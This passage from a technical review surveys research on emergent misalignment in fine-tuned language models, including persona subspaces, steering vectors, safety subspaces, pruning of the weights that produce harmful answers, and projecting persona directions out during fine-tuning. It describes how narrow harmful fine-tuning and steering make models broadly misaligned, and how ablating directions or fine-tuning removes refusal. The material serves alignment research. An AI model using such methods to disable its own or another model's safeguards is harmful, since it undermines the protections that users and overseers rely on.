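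The strongest contrary evidence comes from a draft by Hunter, which compares steering vectors from six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three were trained on the usual medical, financial and sports data, and a fourth was an independent replication of the medical model. Hunter trained the other two, one on malicious answers and one on helpful but profanity-filled answers.

The two medical vectors had a cosine of 0.85, and the financial and sports vectors had a cosine of 0.75. The cosines were near zero or negative between these two pairs, and between either pair and the profanity and malicious vectors. The average medical vector was 100 degrees from the average of the profanity and malicious vectors. Hunter concludes that there are at least three independent mechanisms.

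This conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because B and the difference-in-means direction were also nearly perpendicular but had related effects. Hunter's steering results show something similar. The profanity and malicious vectors were 57 to 64% effective on the financial, sports and medical models, although vectors from those three models were only 12 to 15% effective on the profanity and malicious models. The draft's introduction is also inconsistent with the conclusion, because it describes a dominant shared component.

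Still, the split between medical advice and the other two subjects is hard to reconcile with the similarity of 0.90 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The models differ in family and size, and Hunter compared steering vectors while Nadaf compared shifts from the original model. There is therefore good evidence for a convergent direction in Qwen models trained on advice datasets, but the finding may not extend to other models or to training on a style such as profanity.

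### Personas as features, vectors and an axis

One explanation for a shared direction is that the original model can already represent many kinds of speaker, and harmful fine-tuning makes it behave more like a bad one. Researchers have looked for these representations in several ways, and how many directions they find depends largely on the method.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in GPT-4o's activations that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was strongly active in misaligned models, and steering with it changed their behaviour. According to Hunter, its activity could reveal misalignment when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, before tests of the model's answers showed any.

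Models trained on obviously wrong advice also activated two features related to sarcasm, and models trained on subtly wrong advice activated one related to understatement. This method therefore finds one prominent feature, the toxic persona, and several others that depend on the training data. As Hunter points out, a sparse autoencoder can find only the features it learned, so it may miss some directions. It may also split a single direction into several features.

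*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a named trait, such as evil or sycophancy. The method prompts the model to show the trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. Hunter reports that these vectors can be used to monitor and control emergent misalignment, and that they transfer between harmful datasets. But the method produces one vector per trait, so the number of vectors depends only on how many traits the researchers chose.

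*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu and colleagues, starts from a model's average activations for different roles. The leading component of these averages, the assistant axis, separates the model's usual assistant role from the others. Explaining most of the differences between roles takes 4 to 19 components, so a model that moves away from the assistant could move towards many different characters, only some of them harmful.

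### A persona subspace extracted before harmful training

Soligo and colleagues' direction compares answers with different words, so it may include differences in topic and style. Nadaf avoids this by keeping the words the same. The method has four steps:

1. The original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, writes an answer under a neutral system prompt.
2. It reads the answer once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless, and once after a prompt that describes the same speaker as carefully cautious.
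3. Nadaf subtracts the activations from the two readings and averages the difference over the answer's tokens.
4. He repeats this with different descriptions, stacks the differences in a matrix, and keeps its four leading singular directions.

The answer is identical in both readings, so the difference reflects what the model was told about the speaker. Nadaf did this separately for four domains, including code and sports, before any harmful fine-tuning.

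The rank of 4 is a setting of the method, so it isn't a measurement of how many persona directions the model has. What Nadaf measured is how much the four subspaces overlap. If u₁ to u₄ and v₁ to v₄ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two of the subspaces, their overlap is

overlap = ¼ Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)²

The overlap between two subspaces equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The average overlap across the six pairs of domains was 0.513, 657 times the value expected by chance. Every pair was between 0.479 and 0.545, so no single pair accounts for the result.

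The domains share only about half of their persona subspaces, since the ratio is 657 and identical subspaces would give 1,280. Random subspaces are also a weak baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so any two contrasts may overlap more than random subspaces do.

Nadaf therefore extracted subspaces for style and topic in the same way. The style subspaces, from contrasts such as formal and casual language, overlapped across domains by 0.801, more than the persona subspaces did. This makes sense because formal language is similar in medicine and programming. So a large overlap between domains isn't enough to identify a persona.

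To check whether the persona directions were just style directions, Nadaf combined the domains into a shared subspace of rank 8 for each type of contrast. The persona subspace overlapped the style subspace by 0.182 and the topic subspace by 0.097, so most of it was distinct from both. The overlap with style was still more than 100 times what would be expected by chance, so the reckless persona includes some style.

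The persona subspace also overlaps the assistant axis, with an average cosine of 0.565 across three layers, so part of what Nadaf found may be a general "less like the assistant" direction. When he removed the assistant direction from the subspace, projecting out the rest during training still prevented misalignment, so the rest matters too.

Steering gives further causal evidence. Adding the extracted persona component to the original model at five increasing strengths produced misaligned answers 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. At the highest of these strengths, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions.

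The interventions show that the subspace contains something that can cause emergent misalignment, but not that all four directions are necessary. Showing that would require separate tests with one, two and three of them.

There may also be other routes to misalignment. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only about a third, much less than Soligo and colleagues achieved with one direction. The more likely reason is that Soligo and colleagues' direction comes from a misaligned model's own answers and so fits its behaviour better. Nadaf's intervening at only three layers could also explain the difference, but this is less likely because Soligo and colleagues got a 76% reduction from a single layer.

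All of this comes from one author's experiments on one model with 14 billion parameters. The original model had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiments can't show whether it learned the persona subspace during pretraining or later training.

### A shared subspace in the weights

The medical, financial and sports fine-tunes also have weight updates in common. Nadaf used these updates to build a shared rank-8 subspace in weight space, which is different from the persona subspace in the activations. He compared it with a random subspace of the same rank by measuring how quickly a loss (a measure of prediction error) rises when the original model's weights move along each direction.

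One theory of emergent misalignment predicts a flat direction, along which the weights can move a long way before the loss rises much. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, whereas along a flat direction it would rise with a higher power. Nadaf found an exponent of 2.001 in the shared subspace and 2.002 in the random one, so neither contained a flat direction.

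The total curvature of the loss along the shared directions was 6.9 times that along the random ones, and it was concentrated in fewer directions. The participation ratio of the curvatures, which can be at most 8, was 3.55 for the shared directions and 7.12 for the random ones. A few weight directions therefore account for most of the loss's sensitivity, but this doesn't mean that 3.55 directions cause misalignment.

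Translating a direction from activations to weights is also hard. Nadaf found that the part of each weight update that writes directly along the persona directions made up only 0.3% of the update's squared length. Fine-tuning can therefore shift the activations along these directions mostly by indirect means, as the rank-1 adapter did with its vector B.

### Concentration and steering are weaker evidence

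Gulati and Raval's figure of ten components, discussed at the start, is also a poor guide to how many directions cause misalignment, because it hardly changed while misalignment nearly doubled. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on images of faces paired with racist answers, using LoRA ranks from 8 to 256. About ten components accounted for 60 to 70% of the variance at every rank, but the average misalignment score on unrelated images rose from 39 to 71 out of 100 as the rank increased.

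Their calculation also doesn't subtract the average activation, which can account for much of the total by itself.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the resulting shift in activations over the coding prompts, and added three times that average to the original model's activations. Harmful answers became more common in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. Vectors from medical, financial and sports training also increased the rate of harmful answers.

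This result shows that a vector from a narrow task can have broad effects. But the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the vector may have weakened refusal instead of creating a misaligned persona. The result also shows only that one direction per layer can cause the effect. As with refusal, many other directions might do the same.

### Predicting which prompts will be affected

Emergent misalignment varies by question. A model fine-tuned on insecure code may almost always answer one question harmlessly but often answer another harmfully. If the original model already contains the relevant structure, its activations might show which questions are at risk of harmful answers.

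Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its programming version. They recorded the original model's activations on each prompt, chose 150 random directions, and squared the activation's component along each one. They then used these squares in a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning.

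On prompts left out of the fit, the activations accounted for 22 to 52% of the variation in scores between prompts (R² of 0.22 to 0.52). In the best case, the typical error fell from 24.1 to 16.4 points on a 100-point scale. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores, R² dropped to about zero.

The prediction clearly works, but it is weak evidence about the number of directions. Random directions can carry almost any information about a prompt, including its subject, and a fine-tuned model may do worse on some subjects than others. Activations from the base model, before chat training, predicted the scores about as well (0.27 to 0.48). The experiment also covered only three combinations of model, training data and test prompts.

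Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations on the training prompts, then tried to reconstruct the shifts on the test prompts from the mean and principal components of the training shifts. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstructions kept improving as they added components, and reached a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 to the actual shifts with 128 components. The whole shift therefore spans many more directions than the few that seem to control misalignment.

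Nadaf made a similar prediction from the first step of training. For 75 groups of questions, he calculated how far the first weight update would move the original model towards a misaligned answer. These predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes he measured over up to 375 steps.

Most of this correlation arises because some questions are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. Insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the educational version in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. Relative to the size of the update, a training step on harmless chat pointed further towards misalignment than a step on insecure code. The first step therefore contains some information about intent, but it would be a poor way to detect harmful data.

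### Eight behaviours with one main dimension

Most of these experiments measure misalignment as a single rate. EMERGE, the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It covers 104 fine-tunes, one for each combination of eight open models and 13 harmful datasets.

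If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 75% is a shift of 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible rise. The average shift was 0.23 after harmful training and −0.02 after training on the harmless controls, most of which used the same prompts.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calculates the effective dimension by subtracting each dataset's average shifts, then taking the participation ratio of the correlations between the eight behaviours. The result is 1.63, compared with 7.38 after shuffling. One component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours increased along it. The second explained 9.8% and mostly reflected deception.

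The fine-tunes nevertheless had quite different profiles. Each model also answered the eight questions from Betley and colleagues as part of the benchmark, and 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes had identical rates on them. In half of these pairs, the shifts in at least one behaviour differed by 0.28 or more. Random variation in the test items would typically produce a difference of 0.07.

Both results can hold because fine-tunes can differ in individual behaviours even when their shifts have a strong shared component. Suppose every shift is the sum of a common part, which varies between fine-tunes with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a separate part for each behaviour, with a standard deviation of 0.115. Any two behaviours then have a correlation of 0.75, and the effective dimension is 1.6. If two fine-tunes have the same common part, their shifts in a single behaviour typically differ by about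 0.16. Across eight behaviours, the largest difference has a median of 0.28.

The effective dimension also leaves out differences between datasets, because the calculation first subtracts each dataset's average. Some of these differences are large. Training on insecure code and on wrong mathematics both gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions, but insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31.

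After this subtraction, the remaining variation is between the eight models. The figure of 1.63 therefore mostly means that models easily misaligned in one way tend to be easily misaligned in others. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Deception fits the common pattern least well. In Gemma-4-31B it shifted by 0.425, while the other seven behaviours each shifted by at most 0.07. This is partly because the model already deceived in 70% of cases, so a rise of 12 percentage points was a large share of the 30 points remaining. Across all the fine-tunes, the rate on the eight questions explained only 28% of the variation in deception, compared with 79% for hostility to humans.

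This limits what we can conclude from ablating a single direction. Soligo and colleagues reduced misalignment to between 0 and 1% on Betley and colleagues' questions, but those questions test deception poorly. The same model could still deceive more than it did before fine-tuning, because of another direction that the questions don't reveal.

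## Checking whether the directions carry safety alone

A direction that controls refusal can also serve other abilities. If it helps the model solve equations, for example, changing it will affect both. Experimental results conflict on how far safety can be separated from a model's other abilities. The clearest evidence against separation comes from large subspaces of a model's weights, while the clearest evidence for it comes from a tiny set of individual weights.

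### Subspaces built from alignment training

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's version from the chat model's and took the singular value decomposition of the difference. The first k left singular vectors, the columns of a matrix Uₖ, are the output directions along which alignment training changed the weight matrix most.

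They then fine-tuned the chat models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. Each fine-tuning update ΔW splits into a part inside the alignment subspace and a part outside it:

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW, where P = UₖUₖᵀ

If the subspace carried only safety, the part of the harmful update inside it should produce most of the new harmfulness, and the part of the mathematics update inside it should add little mathematical ability.

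Neither kind of update favoured the alignment subspace. The share of its squared length that lay inside grew in proportion to k and was about the same as for random subspaces. But the inside part had a larger effect on behaviour than an equally large part from a random subspace. The table shows how much of each effect remained when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions, as a percentage of the effect of the whole update:

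| Chat model | Mathematics gain, alignment directions | Mathematics gain, random directions | Added harmfulness, alignment directions | Added harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 17 | 39 | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 12 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, because the model's behaviour is sensitive to any change along them. This fits the two smallest models well, but in the three larger ones, the alignment directions have a bigger advantage over random directions for harmfulness than for mathematics. The percentages are rough, especially for Qwen-2.5 7B, whose accuracy rose by only 7 points in total, but they suggest that the directions may be somewhat specific to safety.

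In another experiment, closer to repair, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, which raised Llama 2 7B's harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08 on a scale of 1 to 5. They then removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematical ability fell faster, so removing the alignment directions gave no selective protection. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5 1.5B didn't help either.

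These experiments rank directions by how much alignment training changed the weights along them, but alignment training teaches a model much more than safety. To isolate safety, Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models only on safe answers, and again found no separate subspace. But this training lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat version, so its leading directions are weak evidence of where effective safety training acts.

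### What subspace overlap can miss

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another. For two updates, let the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ be the leading perpendicular directions that hold a chosen share of each one's squared length, with k₁ and k₂ columns. Then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With equal ranks, this is the measure Nadaf used for persona subspaces. A subspace spanned by axes 1 and 2 has an overlap of 0.5 with one spanned by axes 2, 3 and 4. Two random subspaces of width d have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which would be 0.3 for these ranks in ten dimensions.

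All the overlaps exceeded chance, and the largest was between the harmful and mathematics updates. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, since the harmful update destroys the safety that the alignment update builds. The result could be partly because the harmful and mathematics runs started from the same chat model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from the developers' much longer training.

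The activations gave a similar result. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations for 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of math problems and two of harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the math set.

Harmful and harmless prompts can still be separable when their overlap is high. Suppose both sets of activations vary along the same 100 directions, but the harmful ones are also shifted along a 101st. Their overlap is 1, the highest possible value, yet the component along the extra direction separates them perfectly. Conversely, if two harmful sets share one direction out of 100 and have nothing else in common, their overlap is only 0.01. The measure is therefore poorly suited to detecting a single safety direction.

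Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a given model. They reject the stronger claim that some subspace holds only safety, survives fine-tuning and can be edited without affecting other abilities. Their results are good evidence against this claim for the large subspaces they built, but much weaker evidence against it for a few well-chosen directions.

### Superposition and the cost of removing directions

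Unrelated abilities can share directions because of superposition, in which a model represents more features (properties of the text, such as its language) than it has dimensions. The model represents each feature along a direction, and with more features than dimensions, these directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, three features in a plane can be spaced 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. Ablating one removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others.

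Two features can interfere much less in a wide model. A space of 5,120 dimensions can hold more than a million directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.1 in absolute value. Ablating one of these directions removes less than 1% of any other's squared length.

The damage grows with the number of directions removed. Ablating k random directions in a space of width d removes, on average, k/d of the squared length of any unrelated feature. That is under 0.1% for four directions out of 5,120, but 25% for a quarter of them. A subspace as large as those in the table would therefore interfere with many unrelated features even if it contained every safety feature. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only 1% of the directions, the updates had too little effect on most models to show whether a small subspace would be more specific to safety.

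Superposition could also contribute to emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning pushes activations by 10 along a direction for bad medical advice, it also raises their component by 1 along any direction with a cosine of 0.1 to that direction. But Soligo and colleagues' topic directions had much higher cosines with the general misalignment direction. Superposition alone is unlikely to produce such high cosines in 5,120 dimensions, so a shared component is the better explanation in that model.

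### Removing individual weights

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found more separation by removing individual weights. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. After disabling refusal in each model, they collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then estimated how much setting each weight w to zero would raise the loss L, which is the negative log-probability of those answers:

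rise in loss ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

The formula multiplies the change in the weight, −w, by the slope of the loss. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 gives a rise in the loss of 0.1, which means the weight helps the model produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues set the weights with the largest rises to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary instructions. They pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

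The pruned models gave much less harmful answers to new requests, even under strong jailbreaks. When Orgad and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the models went back to refusing. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of usable instructions, so pruning did more than make refusal stronger.

The same weights also seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using only malware requests, leaving out any that overlapped with the category they would test. Removing those weights also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The weights they found for malware and for physical harm overlapped substantially, but neither set overlapped much with the weights for answering trivia questions.

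Most other abilities survived, including recognising harmful requests and explaining why they are harmful. Instruction following suffered most, and the models refused harmless questions about personal finance more often. Other abilities survived partly because Orgad and colleagues chose how many weights to prune by checking trivia accuracy, generally accepting losses of up to 10%. But removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect. The same method failed to isolate factual knowledge, so it doesn't find a separate mechanism for every ability.

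Alignment training appears to create much of this separation. Reducing harmful answers usually damaged general ability more in base models than in aligned ones. Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training. Before preference training (DPO), the separation depended largely on refusal and disappeared when they disabled refusal. From DPO onwards, they could weaken harmful answers even with refusal disabled. Larger models also showed more separation.

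In a separate experiment, Orgad and colleagues identified weights that supported emergent misalignment and removed them before narrow fine-tuning on medical advice, extreme sports or financial advice. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but they gave misaligned answers less often outside the training subject, often even when the removed weights had been identified using a different subject. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, so emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests seem to depend on different weights.

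*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also points to a small set of components. It traces a signal about harmfulness from the early layers to a few neurons in the final layer that determine whether the model answers or refuses.

### Why the two approaches disagree

Removing a weight can be more selective than removing a direction. Suppose one output coordinate of a matrix is the sum of two inputs, one active for harmful requests and the other for mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues project out directions on the output side, so removing this coordinate would remove the contributions of both inputs. Setting the weight on the first input to zero would remove only that input's contribution and keep the one for mathematics.

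Besides using different units, the two studies selected them differently. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that mattered for harmful answers and excluded those that mattered for ordinary ones, while Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by the size of the change in training. Orgad and colleagues also used larger models and studied how models write harmful content, an ability that may be easier to separate than everything alignment training changes.

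Any of these differences could explain the result, because neither experiment compares weights and directions on the same behaviour in the same model. If researchers chose a few directions for their effect on harmful answers and excluded those needed for ordinary tasks, the remaining directions might be just as specific as the weights.

### A small rank is not a mark of safety

Ordinary concepts also have low ranks. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* uses the same measure, counting the components that hold 95% of the squared length, for the contrasts between English and French and between questions and statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, these contrasts took 32 to 35 components, compared with 12 for safety. In Gemma-2-9B, they took 31 to 37, compared with 17 for safety. Safety is therefore about 2.7 times as concentrated in Llama and 1.9 times in Gemma, but all these counts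 are about 1% of the model's width or less.

Even this difference may not be about safety, because a larger average shift for harmful requests would be enough to lower the uncentred count. Nakamura's ablations are better evidence, but Nakamura measured only their effect on refusal, so the results don't show whether the directions also support other abilities.

### Base models can already separate harmful prompts

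A direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts may not come from safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests this with a linear probe, a classifier that scores each activation by its component along one learned direction. It measures the probe's success by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

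Probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and two OLMo-2 models, and 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned versions, with identical tokens as input. At the same layer, the aligned version scored only 0.026 to 0.043 higher than the base version, so most of the separation existed before alignment.

The wording of the prompts accounts for part of the separation. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts. It scored 0.992 on a more common comparison between harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another, so a probe could score very high on that comparison by detecting only vocabulary.

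The separation also survives training that destroys refusal. The same researchers fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples, after which the models refused almost no harmful requests. Probes trained before this fine-tuning still had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. But the probes' original thresholds often stopped working. In 49 of 72 tests, accuracy was at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

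This can happen because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmful prompts score 4, harmless prompts score 1, and the threshold is 2.5. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful prompts still score higher, but both groups fall below the threshold. In a test on new prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts raised average accuracy from 60% to 71%. The reset changed only the probe's decisions and didn't make the model refuse again.

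An intact harmfulness direction is poor evidence that a model is still safe. The model may represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests even if that difference no longer affects whether it answers.

### Tests for a claim of specificity

Anyone who claims that certain directions or weights are specific to safety should first show that intervening on them changes safety more than intervening on a matched random control. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues passes this test, and so do the weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned. Nakamura's leading directions also pass, although random subspaces are only a partial control. The harmfulness probe doesn't qualify, because it reads activations without changing them.

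The intervention should also spare other abilities, including the ability to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The alignment subspaces of Ponkshe and colleagues fail this test. Nadaf's persona subspace also fails, because it overlaps with style and removing it during training also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Ablating the refusal direction mostly spares general knowledge and mathematics but lowers TruthfulQA scores. Pruning the weights spares performance on most benchmarks but not on harmless financial questions.

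The effect should carry over to kinds of harm that played no part in the selection. Orgad and colleagues excluded the target category when selecting weights, and the effect still carried over to it. Applying the method to an unrelated ability, as they did with factual knowledge, also helps check that it doesn't find a separate mechanism for every ability.

The evidence for specificity to safety is strongest for the pruned weights, but they help a model produce harmful answers, which is different from refusal. Among the activation directions, the refusal direction comes closest to being specific to safety, but it controls refusal in general more than good judgement about what to refuse, since adding it makes a model reject harmless requests too.

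## Keeping narrow fine-tuning away from the directions

A direction can help prevent fine-tuning damage even if it serves other abilities besides safety. Its usefulness depends on whether acting on it stops the harmful change and how much of the intended training survives. Researchers have tried removing directions during training, adding them, penalising growth along them, and strengthening the alignment update beforehand.

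### Several ways to act on one coordinate

Suppose an activation's component along a persona direction starts at 0, and the training loss is the squared distance between this component and 3. Let w be the amount that the fine-tuned weights contribute to the component. The researcher intervenes only during training, so afterwards the component equals w.

| Intervention during training | Quantity that training minimises | w after training |
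|---|---|---|
| None | (w − 3)² | 3 |
| Project out the direction | (0 − 3)² | 0 |
| Add 3 along the direction | (w + 3 − 3)² | 0 |
| Subtract 3 along the direction | (w − 3 − 3)² | 6 |
| Penalise growth along the direction | (w − 3)² + 2w² | 1 |

Projection keeps w at 0 because changing it no longer affects the loss. Adding 3 also keeps w at 0, because the data already fit. Subtracting 3 backfires because the weights must contribute 6 to bring the component up to 3, and the 6 remains when the subtraction stops.

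A real model has many other coordinates. Projection leaves the loss in the example at 9, so training will change any other coordinate that can lower it. Adding 3 leaves no loss for such changes to reduce.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, which has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the narrow data, so that it becomes misaligned.
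2. Compare the copy with the original model to find candidate directions.
3. Have a person interpret the candidates and select the ones that seem related to misalignment.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the narrow data while projecting out the selected directions, then stop projecting before using the model.

The candidates can be principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A single principal component often mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions dₖ from many activations, and approximates each activation as

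h ≈ b + Σ zₖdₖ

where b is a constant vector and zₖ is the strength of feature k. Training the autoencoder keeps most strengths at zero for any given activation. The directions needn't be perpendicular, and there can be many more of them than the model's width. A single feature is therefore often easier to interpret than a principal component.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that CAFT reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using principal components, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Nadaf notes that the results vary severalfold across models and between the two kinds of direction.

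The human selection step is essential. According to Nadaf, projecting out the leading principal components without this step removed the misalignment but also destroyed performance on the intended task. Casademunt and colleagues found that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well as CAFT, so CAFT is mainly useful when the trainer can't change the data.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version with one persona direction, the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf's detailed account of their results, projecting out this direction during LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction left the rate at 4.4%. The model kept its coding skill. In a 32B model with all its weights fine-tuned on openly harmful advice, the same method cut the rate from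 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing one direction reduced misalignment considerably in these models but didn't prevent it completely.

### Projecting out the persona subspace

Nadaf's method doesn't require a misaligned model, because he extracts the persona subspace from the original one. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, he projected out up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

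h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona subspace at that layer. Training applied the projection to every token on every pass.

The projection also changed the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the earlier layers receive g − QQᵀg. Training therefore gets no signal to move the activation along the persona directions at that layer. Nadaf removed the projection before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned while those directions were blocked.

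He also tried removing the persona directions from the weight updates instead of the activations. The table gives the main results of both experiments. Narrow adherence is the share of answers to financial questions that show the trained reckless behaviour.

| Fine-tuning run | Misaligned answers (%) | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 27.7 | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0 | 0.000 |
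| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5 | 0.894 |
| LoRA on two matrices per layer | 26.7 | 0.801 |
| Persona directions removed from weight gradient | 26.6 | 0.819 |
| Only persona directions kept in weight gradient | 11.5 | 0.507 |

The activation results are stable. The first three rows each combine three training runs and 2,100 answers. With the persona subspace removed, the model gave no misaligned answers a quarter, halfway or three quarters of the way through training. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. When Nadaf trained the model on extreme-sports advice instead, the projection cut the rate from 25.9% to zero. The average coherence score also rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the model didn't avoid misaligned answers by writing nonsense.

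The random control is weaker than it looks because a random subspace of rank 4 holds on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length in a model of this width, and the persona subspace holds much more. Removing any four directions that the model uses heavily might interfere with training. Nadaf drew only one random subspace and did not test a random subspace that held as much of the activation as the persona subspace. Projecting out the style subspace from the same model would also have been a harder test.

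### Why narrow adherence can't show selectivity

The fall in adherence from 0.902 to 0.000 suggests that the projection also removed the behaviour the model was supposed to learn. But adherence and misalignment both come from the judge's alignment score. An answer to an unrelated question counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30, and an answer to a financial question counts as showing the narrow behaviour if it scores below 50.

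Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 20 on both kinds of question, and projection raises both scores to 92. Misalignment and adherence then both fall to zero. The results would be the same whether projection had removed a harmful persona, the ability to portray any character, or just the effect of the training data.

No run raised alignment substantially while preserving the narrow behaviour. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same projection, but adherence for that model means giving well-aligned answers, so a general rise in alignment would guarantee a high score. Adherence also persisted when Nadaf removed the random subspace or filtered the weight gradient, but neither intervention improved alignment.

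The task itself adds to the difficulty, because giving reckless financial advice may be part of the disposition that spreads to other subjects. A better test would check whether the model can still write a villain's dialogue or explain malware when asked, and score this separately from alignment. Nadaf built such a test but did not run it, or any test of general abilities, on the model trained with the activation projection.

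The insecure-code experiment is better evidence that a projection can be selective, because coding skill doesn't depend on an alignment score. The reduction was smaller in that experiment, from 4.75% to 1.6%, but the model kept its coding skill.

### Constraining the weights instead of the activations

To keep the LoRA update BA from writing along the persona subspace, Nadaf filtered the gradient of B at every step:

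∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

Here U contains the persona directions from all three layers, at most 12 in total. For this experiment he trained only the two matrices in each layer that write directly to the residual stream, so the baseline for the weight-gradient rows is the 26.7% from ordinary training of those two matrices. Compared with that baseline, the filter made no difference.

One likely reason is that training reaches the persona directions mostly indirectly. An updated matrix can write along some other direction, which the original weights of a later layer then convert into the persona direction. Projecting the activations removes the persona component wherever it came from, while filtering the weight gradient blocks only the direct route. Keeping only the persona part of the gradient still produced 11.5% misaligned answers, so the direct route can cause misalignment, but training can also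 cause it without that route.

Nadaf then blocked a different set of weight directions, the shared rank-8 subspace he had built from three misaligned models' weight updates. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers, measured as a difference in log-probability, by 0.541 nats, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace. The evidence for the drop in preference was borderline when he treated similar prompts as one group (p = 0.052). The share of answers judged misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

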